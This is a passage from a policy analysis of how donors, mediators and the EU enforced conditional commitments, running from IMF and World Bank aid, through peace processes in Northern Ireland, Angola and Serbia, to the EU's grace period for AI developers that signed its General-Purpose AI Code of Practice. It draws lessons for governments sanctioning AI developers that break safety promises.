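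For countries that were not friends, inflation 20 percentage points higher was associated with about $16 million less from the Bank, compared with a typical annual payment of $119 million. These countries also received less if they failed to devalue their currency. For friends, neither inflation nor the exchange rate had a detectable effect in the full sample. The pattern disappeared for countries without an adjustment loan, which makes it more likely that Kilby was measuring enforcement. Friends made up 87% of his observations, so even this indirect sign of enforcement applied to only a small share of cases.

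Kilby also found little support for the Samaritan's dilemma. If the Bank kept paying out of compassion, poor countries and those hit by war or natural disasters should have received more of the money it had committed, but poverty, war and disasters made little difference. His evidence is indirect, and friends may have had easier conditions from the start, though he doubts this explains the whole gap. *Do domestic politics shape US influence in the World Bank* adds that the favouritism came from years when the president's party did not control Congress. Presidents may have turned to the Bank when they could not get aid for their allies through Congress.

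The IMF stopped payments much more often. Its own researchers found that non-compliance interrupted 70% of its 1990s programmes at some point. Makena, in *Why Governments Won't Comply*, cites an estimate that the IMF paid out the full amount under only 35% of its arrangements between 1973 and 1997, though some borrowers may not have needed the rest.

Stone used monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000 to measure how long these suspensions lasted. He estimated that the average suspension would last almost 24 months for a country receiving the least American aid, and less than six for one receiving the most, such as Egypt. The difference is uncertain, but with 95% confidence it is at least 4.7 months. Membership of the franc zone, a currency union that France backs, shortened suspensions by almost 17 months. Commonwealth membership shortened them by about a year, although the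 true figure could be anywhere from two weeks to two years.

Countries that received a lot of American aid also broke their conditions sooner after returning to good standing. A country with no American aid stayed in good standing at least nine months longer than Egypt did when its aid was highest. Stone attributes this to the shorter suspensions given to favoured borrowers, which deter less, so these borrowers breach more often and the IMF suspends them more often. Someone who only counted suspensions would therefore think the IMF was strictest with the countries it treated most leniently. Judging an AI regulator by how many sanctions it imposed could lead to the same mistake.

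This is some of the most direct evidence that tolerance reduces later compliance, but it isn't conclusive. American aid might itself have encouraged bad policies. Stone answers that aid from France and Britain had no such effect. However, members of the franc zone and the Commonwealth also had shorter suspensions. By his theory they should have breached more often, but he found no clear sign that they did.

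### When threats worked

Donors have also attached political conditions to aid, such as holding elections, respecting human rights or keeping to peace terms. During the Cold War, African governments could doubt threats to cut aid if they broke these conditions, because Western donors did not want to lose allies to the Soviet Union. In *Conditioning the Effects of Aid* (2004), Thad Dunning reanalysed data on sub-Saharan African countries from 1975 to 1997 to test whether the threats became more effective after the Cold War. He found that aid had a small positive effect on democracy, but only in the post-Cold War period. This fits the idea that conditions work better when the threat to cut aid is credible, although the collapse of the Soviet Union also encouraged democratic movements that had nothing to do with aid.

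In November 1991 Kenya's donors jointly withheld new aid, and within weeks President Daniel arap Moi agreed to legalise opposition parties. He won the election that followed. The same government had earlier reversed its agricultural reform, but this time its donors were acting together and needed it less as an ally. Kenyan protesters had also been demanding the change, so donor pressure was not the only cause.

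Allison Carnegie and Nikolay Marinov used a more reliable way to measure the effect of aid in *Foreign Aid, Human Rights, and Democracy Promotion* (2017). The presidency of the Council of the European Union rotates among member states, and former colonies receive more European aid when their former colonizer holds it while the budget is being prepared. This extra aid improved human rights and democracy, but the gains faded once it stopped. The study can't separate the effect of conditions from that of the money, but it suggests that donors have to keep offering a benefit if they want the improvement to last.

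Desha Girod and Jennifer Tobin's *Take the Money and Run* (2016) links recipients' compliance with aid agreements to their other sources of income. A government that can easily raise money elsewhere has less reason to comply. ECPR, a European association of political scientists, reported in a research workshop outline that some studies find political conditions work for particular pairs of donors and recipients, while most case studies find them ineffective or hard to apply.

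### Proposed repairs

Donors usually decide in advance how much each country will get, so an official who withholds money has to explain why it is unspent. *Why conditional aid does not work* (Svensson, 2003) proposed that donors instead set one budget for a group of countries and divide it according to their relative performance. Hypothetically, an agency might set aside 100 for two countries and pay 70 to the one that reformed and 30 to the other. It would still spend its whole budget, and the money withheld from one country would help people in the other.

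A shared budget isn't enough by itself, because the donor in the earlier example had one and used it to compensate the country that hadn't reformed. The proposal works better if aid achieves more in countries with good policies. If 10 in aid does as much good in the reforming country as 20 does in the other, even a compassionate donor has a reason to reward reform. GSDRC's *Why conditional aid does not work* lists other difficulties. Recipients could agree among themselves to do little, competition could be costly, and managers in aid agencies might resist losing their discretion.

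A government could apply the same idea to AI developers through its contracts. If a developer broke a safety promise, the government could give the work to a rival, so rivals would have a reason to press for this sanction. This would fail if only one developer could do the work.

Another proposal, selectivity, is to give more aid to governments that already have good policies. *What sort of conditions should there be on aid* argues that a fixed budget reduces poverty more if it goes to countries that can use it well. Dollar and Svensson likewise concluded that donors should identify reformers instead of trying to create them. But Clist, Isopi and Morrissey, in *Selectivity on Aid Modality*, found little evidence that donors had used policy to decide how much each country received. Selectivity also gives up leverage over governments with poor policies, where it may matter most. Similarly,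 if governments offered benefits only to AI developers with good safety records, they would have little influence over other developers, unless those developers thought they could qualify.

The United States created an aid agency, the Millennium Challenge Corporation, in 2004 to apply selectivity. It chooses countries by published indicators of governance, social spending and economic policy, and signs agreements with them that usually last five years. It has stopped payments several times. In 2009 it ended its agreement with Madagascar after a coup, and cut about $62 million from a $175 million agreement with Nicaragua after disputed local elections. Nicaragua did not rerun the elections. Venezuela was giving Nicaragua several hundred million dollars a year at the time, which made the loss easier to bear.

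The agency suspended a $350 million agreement with Malawi in March 2012, after a violent crackdown on protesters and other problems. President Bingu wa Mutharika died in April, and his successor, Joyce Banda, quickly changed course. The agency restored the agreement in June. It showed that it would lift a sanction promptly once a government corrected the problems, but in Malawi the change of president made this possible.

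The prospect of winning an agreement may have more effect than the threat of losing one. Hannes Öhler, Peter Nunnenkamp and Axel Dreher concluded in *Does Conditionality Work?* (2012) that governments hoping to qualify improved their control of corruption soon after the United States announced the scheme. The incentive weakened as the timing and amount of the money became less certain. Recipients therefore have to believe in the reward as well as the sanction. The United States damaged belief in the reward in 2025, when it closed its main aid agency and cancelled most of its programmes, including those in countries that had kept their promises.

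In a 2016 review, Bourguignon and Gunning listed four main obstacles to conditional aid: governments can divert the money or ignore the reforms, donors' threats are not credible, donors compete with one another, and monitoring is expensive. Researchers had described most of these problems by 2000, so the proposed fixes had evidently not solved them.

### What decided the outcome

A donor's threat to withhold aid was more credible when the donor had an alternative to funding that recipient. The United States could not easily replace Egypt as an ally in the Middle East, and a World Bank official with a budget for one country could not spend it in another. A government that relies on a single AI developer for military work is in a similar position, and the developer probably knows that the government cannot easily replace it.

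The recipient's alternatives also mattered. Diego Hernandez found in *Are "New" Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?* (2017) that the World Bank attached fewer conditions to its loans to African countries when they also received aid from China. A recipient with another source of aid is like the firm in the earlier formal model that loses little by leaving. The largest AI developers can raise billions from investors and customers, so a government grant gives little leverage over them. They would find it much harder to replace access to the European market.

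It also mattered who lost when the payments stopped. Stone found no evidence that coups were more common when a country was out of good standing with the IMF, which weakens one common argument for leniency. But by his best estimate, cabinet governments in good standing lasted more than a year longer, so politicians had a personal reason to keep receiving the money. Withholding money can also hurt other people. In an article republished by Global Policy Forum, a critic complained that the IMF withheld money from Kenya over corruption after the government had already counted on it in its 2000–2001 budget.

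For the same reason, a government would do better to cancel an AI developer's contract than to stop testing its models, because stopping the tests could hurt the public more than the developer.

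## Peace agreements and partial sanctions against parties in breach

Mediators in civil wars have a stronger reason than aid donors to tolerate a breach, because a party they expel may start fighting again. A typical peace agreement requires armed groups to keep a ceasefire, gather their soldiers in camps, hand over their weapons and accept the result of an election. The groups often comply late or only in part, and until they have disarmed, they can go back to war. One party did so in Angola in 1992, and about 300,000 people died. Stowe's *International partners boost peace agreement success, Notre Dame study finds* reports that almost four in ten peace agreements over the past 50 years failed within five years.

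Mediators have sometimes used partial sanctions, which take something away from a party but let it stay in the process or return to it. In Northern Ireland, for example, the British and Irish governments excluded a party from peace talks for 17 days. In 1997, the political scientist Stephen Stedman first published the best-known guide to when such measures work.

### Limited, greedy and total spoilers

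Stedman (2000), in *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, defines "spoilers" as leaders and parties who see an emerging peace as a threat and use violence to undermine it. Some never signed the agreement, while others signed it and then broke their promises, complying just enough to look sincere. He divides spoilers into three types by their aims, and mediators' responses into inducement, socialisation and coercion.

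Inducement means giving the party what it asks for, such as protection, money or recognition. In socialisation, mediators set rules of acceptable conduct, reward and punish the party accordingly, and keep trying to persuade it that the rules are worth following. Coercion covers force and other punishments, including threats to withdraw peacekeepers. It also includes what Stedman calls the "departing train", in which mediators announce that the process will go ahead on a fixed date with or without the party.

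| Type of spoiler | Aim | Response that Stedman recommends | Risk of choosing the wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A specific demand, such as safety for its followers or a share of power | Inducement, if the other parties can accept the demand | Force may lead it to fight harder |
| Greedy | As much as it can get at an acceptable cost | Socialisation over a long period, with some coercion | Concessions alone lead it to ask for more |
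| Total | All power, whatever the cost | Defeat it by force, or go ahead without it | Concessions make it stronger, and it ignores threats |

Mediators can easily misjudge a party's type, because the same breach can have different causes. A group that refuses to disarm may be afraid of its enemies, may want a better deal, or may be planning to seize power. Its leader may want peace but fear a revolt by his followers. Stedman found that mediators often choose inducement by default, without asking whether it suits the party.

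Conditional funding did suit RENAMO, the rebel movement in Mozambique, which signed a peace agreement in 1992 and then boycotted its implementation for three months. The United Nations envoy, Aldo Ajello, had a $15 million fund from Italy to turn the movement into a political party, and he released the money as RENAMO complied. RENAMO had no diamonds or timber to sell, so it could not easily replace the money. But each concession encouraged it to make new demands. Ajello threatened to end the UN mission in October 1993, and RENAMO cooperated for a time. As the election approached, the threat lost credibility, because nobody believed the UN would spend $800 million and then leave before the vote. RENAMO still tried to boycott the election, and the neighbouring governments had to warn its leader that they would not accept any obstruction.

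When the Khmer Rouge refused to disarm in Cambodia, the UN used the "departing train" strategy. It invited the group to return but held the 1993 election without it, moving peacekeepers to protect the vote. China and Thailand, which had backed the Khmer Rouge, supported the election, and the group later split and declined. While it concentrated on the Khmer Rouge, the UN tolerated serious breaches by the existing Cambodian government, whose police were attacking and killing opponents. UN officials believed they could not hold the election without that government. After losing, its leaders threatened to break up the country and gained more power than their votes had earned, and in 1997 they drove their coalition partner out by force.

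A sanction against one party can also help a more dangerous party. In Rwanda, the UN threatened to withdraw its peacekeepers unless the president carried out a peace agreement he had signed. The threat put pressure on him but encouraged Hutu extremists outside the agreement, who wanted the peacekeepers gone and later committed genocide.

Stedman called his findings provisional, and they rest on five cases. He judged success by whether the spoiler became weaker relative to its opponents, not by whether it kept its promises. His types are hard to apply even with hindsight. He classes UNITA, the Angolan rebel movement, as greedy, but writes that its leader saw the conflict in all-or-nothing terms and believed he had a right to rule the whole country, which sounds like a total spoiler.

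An AI developer that breaches a safety commitment isn't using violence and can usually be expected to weigh the consequences, so it is more like the limited and greedy types than the total one. A developer that objects only to revealing a trade secret may comply fully once the government agrees to keep the secret. Another may treat each extension as a reason to ask for the next. A government won't know at first which kind of developer it is dealing with, so it should say in advance how many extensions it will give.

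### Northern Ireland

The conflict in Northern Ireland killed about 3,500 people over three decades. The Irish Republican Army (IRA) fought to end British rule, and Sinn Féin was its allied political party. Unionists, who wanted to remain in the United Kingdom, did not want to negotiate with a party whose allies kept their guns. The British government at first demanded that the IRA give up some weapons before Sinn Féin could join talks.

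In January 1996 an international commission led by George Mitchell, a former US senator, proposed that disarmament take place during the talks instead. It also set six conditions for joining the talks, known as the Mitchell Principles. Parties had to commit to exclusively peaceful means, to the total disarmament of paramilitary groups, and to independent verification of that disarmament. They also had to renounce force and oppose its use by others, accept the outcome of the talks, and work to stop "punishment" killings and beatings. In February the IRA ended its ceasefire with a bomb in London that killed two people, and the governments kept Sinn Féin out when talks began in June. The IRA restored its ceasefire in July 1997, and Sinn Féin accepted the principles and joined the talks in September.

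In February 1998 the police concluded that the IRA had killed two men in Belfast. The British and Irish governments excluded Sinn Féin from the peace talks on 20 February, but said it could return on 9 March if the ceasefire held. It returned two weeks after that date, in time for the final negotiations, and the parties reached the Good Friday Agreement on 10 April. The governments had treated a small loyalist party, the Ulster Democratic Party, in much the same way. It had left the talks in January, just before the governments could exclude it for killings by its paramilitary allies, and returned four weeks later.

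The other parties were close to settling the main questions when the exclusion kept Sinn Féin out of talks it wanted to attend. The exclusion ended soon enough for the party to sign the agreement. Permanent exclusion would have punished the two killings more harshly, but it would have left the IRA little reason to keep its ceasefire.

The governments were much more patient about weapons. Under the Good Friday Agreement, the parties promised to use any influence they had to achieve disarmament within two years of the referendums of May 1998. They promised only effort, so Sinn Féin could argue that it had complied even if the IRA did not disarm. In August 1999 Mo Mowlam, the British minister responsible for Northern Ireland, ruled that the IRA's ceasefire had not broken down, although the IRA had killed a man and smuggled weapons from the United States. By the deadline of May 2000 the IRA had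 given up no weapons, while the British government was releasing the last eligible prisoners.

The British government suspended Northern Ireland's new power-sharing government in February 2000, after ten weeks, because the IRA had not begun to disarm. In May the IRA promised to put its weapons beyond use and to let international inspectors see some of its arms dumps, and Britain restored the power-sharing government later that month. The IRA first destroyed some weapons in October 2001, and did so twice more in the next two years, but it kept the details secret and many unionists did not trust it. In October 2002, Britain suspended the power-sharing government again after police alleged that republicans had been spying inside it. This suspension lasted until 2007 and removed every party's ministers from office, including those of parties that had broken no promise.

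Until January 2004, British ministers had to judge whether the IRA was in breach while they were negotiating with Sinn Féin. That month the British and Irish governments gave the task of judging breaches to an Independent Monitoring Commission, which reported regularly on paramilitary activity and could recommend measures against parties linked to it. In its first report, that April, the commission recommended financial penalties against Sinn Féin and the Progressive Unionist Party, which had links to a loyalist paramilitary group, the Ulster Volunteer Force. The British government withdrew the grants for their work in the Northern Ireland Assembly for a year, which cost Sinn Féin about £120,000.

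In December 2004 robbers stole £26.5 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast, and the commission concluded that the IRA was responsible. The British government withheld Sinn Féin's Assembly grant for another year, and the House of Commons withdrew about £400,000 in allowances from the party's four members of parliament. In July 2005 the IRA announced the end of its armed campaign. In September an international disarmament body reported that the IRA had put all its weapons beyond use, and two clergymen confirmed that they had watched. The government restored the grant from November, and the Commons restored the allowances in early 2006.

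The IRA disarmed within 18 months of the fines, but the fines were tiny compared with the proceeds of the robbery, and several other pressures were stronger. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American politicians had much less patience with armed groups. In January 2005 IRA members were involved in the murder of Robert McCartney outside a Belfast bar, and his sisters' campaign for justice embarrassed Sinn Féin in Ireland and in Washington. Sinn Féin was also winning more votes on both sides of the Irish border, and the IRA's weapons made it harder to win more. The Democratic Unionist Party, the largest unionist party after 2003, refused to share power until the IRA disarmed.

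The Progressive Unionist Party offers a rough comparison. It lost its grant at the same time as Sinn Féin, but its ally, the Ulster Volunteer Force, did not disarm until 2009. The party had one seat in the Assembly and no prospect of leading a government, so it had much less to gain from disarmament. This suggests that the prospect of office mattered more than the fines. The commission's reports may also have mattered more than the fines, because other parties could cite them when refusing to govern with Sinn Féin.

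The governments' tolerance of the IRA's failure to disarm before 2004 probably helped to weaken parties that had kept their promises. The moderate unionists, who had agreed to share power before the IRA disarmed, looked foolish each time it failed to do so. In the Assembly election of November 2003 they lost their lead to the Democratic Unionist Party, which had opposed the agreement, and Sinn Féin overtook the moderate nationalists. However, the IRA never returned to full-scale war, which it might have done if the governments had expelled Sinn Féin in 2000.

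The governments' sanctions against Sinn Féin either lasted for a stated period or ended when an outside body confirmed that the IRA had changed its conduct. AI developers would benefit from similar clarity. If a government suspended a developer from a public contract until an independent evaluator confirmed that the developer had run a missing test, the developer would know what it had to do to regain the contract. Officials would also find it harder to restore the contract early as a favour.

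### Angola

In Angola, outside governments were patient with UNITA, and the war resumed twice. UNITA and the Angolan government signed the Bicesse Accords in May 1991, promising to gather and reduce their armies, form a joint one and hold elections. By May 1992 about 70% of the estimated 160,000 soldiers had reported to assembly points, but only 6,000 had left their army. Stedman describes signs that UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, was preparing to fight. UNITA hid weapons and moved soldiers into new parts of the country. A senior aide to Savimbi defected and told the United States about a plan for a surprise offensive.

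The elections took place in September 1992 even though both armies still existed. President Eduardo dos Santos won about 49.5% of the vote and Savimbi 40%, so the law required a second round. Savimbi claimed fraud, but UN checks did not support the claim. He then sent his army to seize territory. American officials in Angola wanted to give him an ultimatum backed by military force. Their superiors in Washington believed he only wanted a better deal, and pressed the Angolan government to share power with him. Some of the officials in Washington had known Savimbi for years as a Cold War ally, and he had influential lobbyists there. Savimbi took the offer as a sign that other countries would tolerate his return to war.

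Savimbi returned to negotiations in November 1993, after the government's army had recovered much of the lost ground, the United States had recognised the government and the UN had imposed sanctions. The two sides signed a second agreement, the Lusaka Protocol, in November 1994. UNITA again kept back many of its best troops and delayed handing over the areas it controlled. The UN had several thousand peacekeepers there, and Human Rights Watch later complained that the mission had kept quiet about much of the evidence of breaches. PA-X, a database of peace agreements, lists a "final timetable" for carrying out the protocol in January 1998, more than three years after the signing. The UN tightened its sanctions, with travel restrictions in 1997 and a ban on UNITA's diamonds in 1998, but full-scale war resumed at the end of that year. The war ended in 2002, within weeks of the army killing Savimbi.

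Earlier sanctions might not have prevented this. Neighbouring countries helped UNITA obtain weapons, which it could pay for with diamonds. The government also bought arms and broke parts of both agreements, so UNITA had some reason for its distrust. Even so, tolerating breaches was much riskier in Angola than in Northern Ireland. The IRA had little prospect of winning a war, while Savimbi's generals were telling him in 1992 that he could take the country by surprise. With each month of delay, more government soldiers deserted, while UNITA's disciplined army remained ready for war. Patience is least appropriate when a party uses the time it gains to make itself harder to sanction later.

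An AI developer could gain from delay in a similar way. If it breaks a promise not to train a more dangerous model before improving its security, it may have finished the model by the time a patient government decides to act.

### War-crimes suspects and membership of the European Union

Croatia and Serbia wanted membership in the European Union, a benefit they could not get elsewhere and that the EU offered in steps. Both countries had a duty to cooperate with the UN tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, but many of their citizens regarded some of the suspects as heroes.

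The EU postponed membership talks with Croatia the day before they were due to start in March 2005, because General Ante Gotovina, whom the tribunal had charged in 2001, was still free. In October the tribunal's chief prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, reported that Croatia was cooperating fully, and the EU opened the talks the same day. Gotovina was still missing, so the EU had accepted evidence of effort without requiring his arrest. Spanish police arrested him in the Canary Islands two months later. The tribunal's appeal judges acquitted him in 2012. Croatia joined the EU in 2013.

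The EU relaxed its condition for Serbia more than once. The main suspects were Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serbs' wartime political leader, and Ratko Mladić, their military commander.

| Date | What the EU did | The suspects |
|---|---|---|
| May 2006 | Suspended talks on an association agreement, an early step towards membership | Serbia had missed a deadline to hand over Mladić |
| June 2007 | Resumed the talks | Serbia had helped to catch another general, but Mladić and Karadžić were free |
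| April 2008 | Signed the agreement, but held back its benefits | Mladić and Karadžić were still free |
| July 2008 | Continued to hold back the benefits | Serbia arrested Karadžić |
| December 2009 | Allowed the trade part of the agreement to take effect | The prosecutor had reported better cooperation, but Mladić was free |
| March 2012 | Made Serbia an official candidate for membership | Serbia had arrested Mladić in May 2011 and the last remaining fugitive that July |

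After the 2006 suspension, Serbia's government accepted a 13-month delay rather than surrender Mladić. The EU then signed the association agreement less than two weeks before a Serbian election, partly to help the parties that favoured membership. Those parties formed the next government, which replaced the head of the security service and arrested Karadžić within two weeks of taking office. Relaxing the condition seems to have helped, since the new government did what the old one had not, but voters may have chosen those parties for other reasons, and Mladić stayed free for another three years. If the EU had held firm, Serbia might have caught him sooner or elected a government that no longer wanted to join.

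The EU gave up less than it seemed to in 2008 because it withheld the agreement's benefits. When it relaxed the condition for one step, it reapplied it to the next, and the later steps were worth more. A lender that pays in instalments, by contrast, has less left to withhold after each payment. The EU's threat was also credible because every member state had to approve each step, so officials who wanted to be lenient could not overlook the breach. The Dutch government was particularly strict because Dutch peacekeepers had failed to protect Srebrenica, where Mladić's forces killed about 8,000 men and boys in 1995.

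A government could use a similar sequence with AI developers, letting a developer bid for ordinary contracts once the developer publishes a safety framework, and for more valuable ones only after an outside evaluator confirms that the developer follows it. If the government excused a delay at the first stage, it could still withhold the more valuable contracts. Its leverage would depend on the developer wanting those contracts as much as Croatia and Serbia wanted membership.

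### Aid tied to the terms of a peace agreement

Donors can apply the same approach with money. In *Investing in Peace* (2002), the economist James Boyce argued that donors should tie reconstruction aid to the promises in a peace agreement, and not only to economic policy. He recommended many small bargains instead of one large threat. For example, a donor might pay for a town's roads if its council lets refugees from another ethnic group return. He would exempt emergency relief, because withholding food punishes people who had no part in the breach. The exemption also makes the threat easier to carry out, since compassion is one reason donors back down, as in the Samaritan's dilemma.

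Donors tried a much less specific version in Sri Lanka. The government and the Tamil Tigers, a separatist movement, had agreed a ceasefire in February 2002 with Norway's help. At a conference in Tokyo in June 2003, donors pledged $4.5 billion over four years and said the aid depended on "substantial and parallel progress" in the peace process. The Tigers, who had walked out of the peace talks in April, did not attend the conference.

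The declaration listed goals such as human rights, the return of displaced people and a political settlement, but did not specify how much money donors would withhold if the parties missed them. The peace talks did not substantially resume, and the largest lenders, Japan, the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank, continued to fund projects. After the tsunami of December 2004, donors promised large new sums for reconstruction. Open war returned in 2006 and continued until the army defeated the Tigers in 2009.

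Nobody can say whether the aid condition would have saved the ceasefire if donors had applied it. Most of the money was for the government, so withholding it would have done little to punish the Tigers and would have penalised the government partly for the Tigers' decision to walk out. A condition that requires progress by both sides lets either block the other's reward. This is a reason to make each AI developer's benefits depend on its own conduct, even when the promise is joint.

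The donors publicly agreed on a condition, let each donor interpret it, and then carried on with their usual projects. They never decided to tolerate the breach, but to outsiders it would have looked as if they had, and this made later conditions from the same donors less believable.

### Comparisons across many agreements

Individual cases can't show how often conditions work, because mediators and researchers remember the dramatic ones. Matanock and Lichtenheld (2022), in *How Does International Intervention Work to Secure Peace Settlements After Civil Conflicts?*, collected data on whether UN-led peacekeeping missions from 1989 to 2012 used conditional incentives, meaning political, economic or legal benefits that depended on compliance with the peace process. Missions that used these incentives were consistently associated with a lower risk of renewed conflict, whether or not they were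 also authorized to use military force. Military coercion was uncommon and not necessary for peace.

This is the closest match to the situation of a government facing AI developers, which also has benefits to offer and little prospect of using force. The main doubt is that missions may have used incentives mostly where the parties already wanted peace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that war resumes in 20% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, and that incentives have no effect. If missions with incentives take on eight easy cases and two hard ones, and the others take on two easy and eight hard, war will resume in 28% of the first group and 52% of the second, so incentives would seem to cut the risk almost in half.

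The association remained after Matanock and Lichtenheld controlled for observable differences between missions, but a party's private willingness to compromise is hard to observe. Their result also concerns the return of war, so it doesn't show directly that parties kept more of their promises. It also doesn't show how much the association with incentives depended on mediators withholding them after a breach.

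The Peace Accords Matrix, a project at the University of Notre Dame, records how far parties carry out individual provisions. *Liberal Peace Implementation and the Durability of Post-war Peace* used the Matrix's data on 34 comprehensive agreements signed after the Cold War. Peace lasted longer where the parties carried out the agreements' liberal provisions, and also where the UN sent peacekeepers. Mechanisms for verifying compliance did not have the same effect.

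That seems to conflict with another finding from the same project. Researchers compared agreements negotiated between 1989 and 2012 and found that parties carried out more of their promises when the texts contained three safeguards: temporary power-sharing, procedures for settling disputes, and verification. Both findings could be right if verification gets more promises carried out but doesn't remove the reasons for war. Parties who distrust each other most may also be more likely to insist on verification, so that it appears more often in fragile agreements and looks less useful than it is.

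The direction of causation is uncertain as well. Carrying out an agreement may preserve peace, but peace also makes it much easier to reform a police force or hold an election. The data cover only signed agreements, so they leave out wars in which demands for tough safeguards prevented a deal.

A study of Colombia avoids some of these problems by comparing promises within one agreement. Madhav Joshi, a researcher at the Peace Accords Matrix, followed 578 commitments in the 2016 accord between the Colombian government and the FARC rebels, from December 2016 to April 2023. More than 30 international actors supported the accord, but they were more involved in some commitments than in others. Stowe reports that Joshi found the parties made more progress on commitments that had international support, and more still where that support was deeper. Joshi attributes this partly to expertise and money,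 and partly to the embarrassment leaders suffer when they neglect a commitment in front of foreign partners.

Because all 578 commitments come from the same country and the same accord, differences between wars can't explain the result. But partners may have chosen the commitments that were easiest to carry out. If they chose those most at risk, as Joshi's account suggests, the true effect could be larger than his estimate. The effects of embarrassment and practical help are also hard to separate, because both came from the same partners. Joshi's institute has an official role in monitoring the accord, so it has an interest in finding that outside involvement works.

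Iván Duque won the Colombian presidency in 2018 after campaigning against the accord, but he did not abandon it. Joshi attributes this to extensive international involvement. Colombia's Constitutional Court had also ruled in 2017 that the next three governments must carry out the accord in good faith, so if Duque had abandoned it, he would have faced a legal obstacle as well as criticism from abroad.

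## The European Union's grace period for signatories of its AI code

Unlike most of the donors and mediators who tolerated breaches, the European Commission set an end date for its leniency. When it invited AI companies to sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025, it promised to be lenient with signatories that could not meet every commitment immediately. The companies knew that the Commission would be able to fine them from 2 August 2026. That date has passed, so outsiders can examine how companies used the grace period and what the Commission did when it ended.

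### The law behind the code

Since 2 August 2025 the AI Act has applied to every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the European Union, whether or not it signed the code. Providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. If a model is advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

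Thirteen independent experts drafted the code, with comments from more than 1,000 interested parties, as Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The code's chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security give companies one way to fulfil most of these duties. The exception is the training-data summary, for which the Commission issued a separate template. A company can therefore follow the whole code and still break the Act by publishing no summary.

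The AI Office, part of the Commission, is responsible for codes of practice and has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). It can therefore make a deal with companies and keep its side. But it also has a reason to be lenient, because it would look bad if few companies signed its code or many left.

Companies benefited from two kinds of leniency in the first year. The Act gave the Commission no power to enforce these rules until August 2026, which helped signatories and non-signatories equally. The Commission also promised signatories, but not other companies, that if they did not carry out every commitment immediately, the AI Office would consider them to "act in good faith" and help them catch up. The Commission gave cybersecurity measures as an example of what might take time. It wrote only that it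 would "not necessarily" treat a shortfall as a broken commitment, so it could still object to a signatory that made no effort.

The Commission could not have fined anyone that year, so the promise to signatories added less than it might seem. It presumably mattered more afterwards, because signatories could expect the AI Office not to hold early shortfalls against them. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, whoever made them.

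### What signing was worth

Signing brings less paperwork and fewer questions from the AI Office. A company that refuses to sign, or later withdraws, doesn't get these benefits but has the same legal duties. Signing may also affect the size of a fine, because the Act requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when setting fines. The Act doesn't specify whether those commitments should raise or lower the amount. A company that had made an honest attempt to follow the code could hope for a smaller fine, but the Commission could also treat a broken commitment as a reason for a larger one.

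By April 2026 the European Commission's list had grown to 28 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and many small European firms. xAI signed only the safety chapter and complained that the copyright provisions went too far. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the list.

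### A disputed bargain

The Commission at first denied that there was a grace period, according to Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist at the regulatory news service MLex. In *What a grace period for AI companies means* (2025), he reported that internal documents and private meetings had confirmed that it was a deliberate incentive for companies to sign. He thought it might have helped persuade OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral to do so, and called the arrangement an implicit bargain.

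The denial was unwise even if the leniency was sensible. Companies that heard about the grace period in private meetings could plan around it, while others had to decide whether to sign without knowing the terms. Other governments and the public also couldn't tell whether the leniency was planned or the result of neglect. The Commission confirmed the policy before most companies had to decide in late July, which removed much of this problem.

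Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act objected mainly to the code's content. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a letter in which seven of them objected to the third draft because assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary". After the final version appeared, a group that included Brando Benifei and Axel Voss complained that the Commission had allowed provisions on public transparency to be removed late and rules on risk to be weakened. They also objected that Parliament had not been consulted on the changes, while most providers had reportedly received the full final draft.

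The Computer & Communications Industry Association made the opposite complaint, calling the final code too prescriptive and saying that companies needed more time. Technology companies had also pressed for a delay in enforcing the Act itself, but the Commission refused, Andrews reported.

Benifei concluded from the concessions that companies now had no excuse for breaking the code. A company that helps to soften a rule and then gets a year to prepare for it has a weak case for leniency once the year is over. But because of the concessions, good compliance with the code would also prove less, for the reason Downs and colleagues gave about shallow treaties.

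### The year without fines

The AI Office spent the year holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff talked with providers about how they assessed and reduced risks. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, described the Office's approach in this period as very cooperative.

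In March 2026 an AI Office official said that some smaller providers had been open but that larger ones had hesitated to share information (Bertuzzi, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, 2026). The official specifically mentioned the training-data summary.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, also found that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries that they could assess, seven months after the duty began. The later deadline for older models probably doesn't explain this in OpenAI's case, because OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty took effect. Uuk, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter*, reported concerns about GPT-5's compliance that September. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz did assess five summaries, mostly from open-source developers. Four passed,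 and Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed.

This is the clearest sign that some companies used the year to postpone a duty they disliked. Small teams had written good summaries, so the task was possible. Large developers face more legal risk from publishing one, because copyright holders are suing several of them and could use a summary as evidence. They might have held back even if fines had been possible from the start. OpenAI and Google had signed the code, but that did not excuse them, because the good-faith promise covered only the code's commitments, and the summary is not one of them.

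Access to models also depended on the companies' goodwill. In May 2026, when the Commission was worried about models with advanced hacking abilities, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that OpenAI had offered access, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage, according to KFGO. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that companies would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, access from August, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Forty of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, so it would have struggled to inspect every provider closely even with full powers.

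### What happened when the year ended

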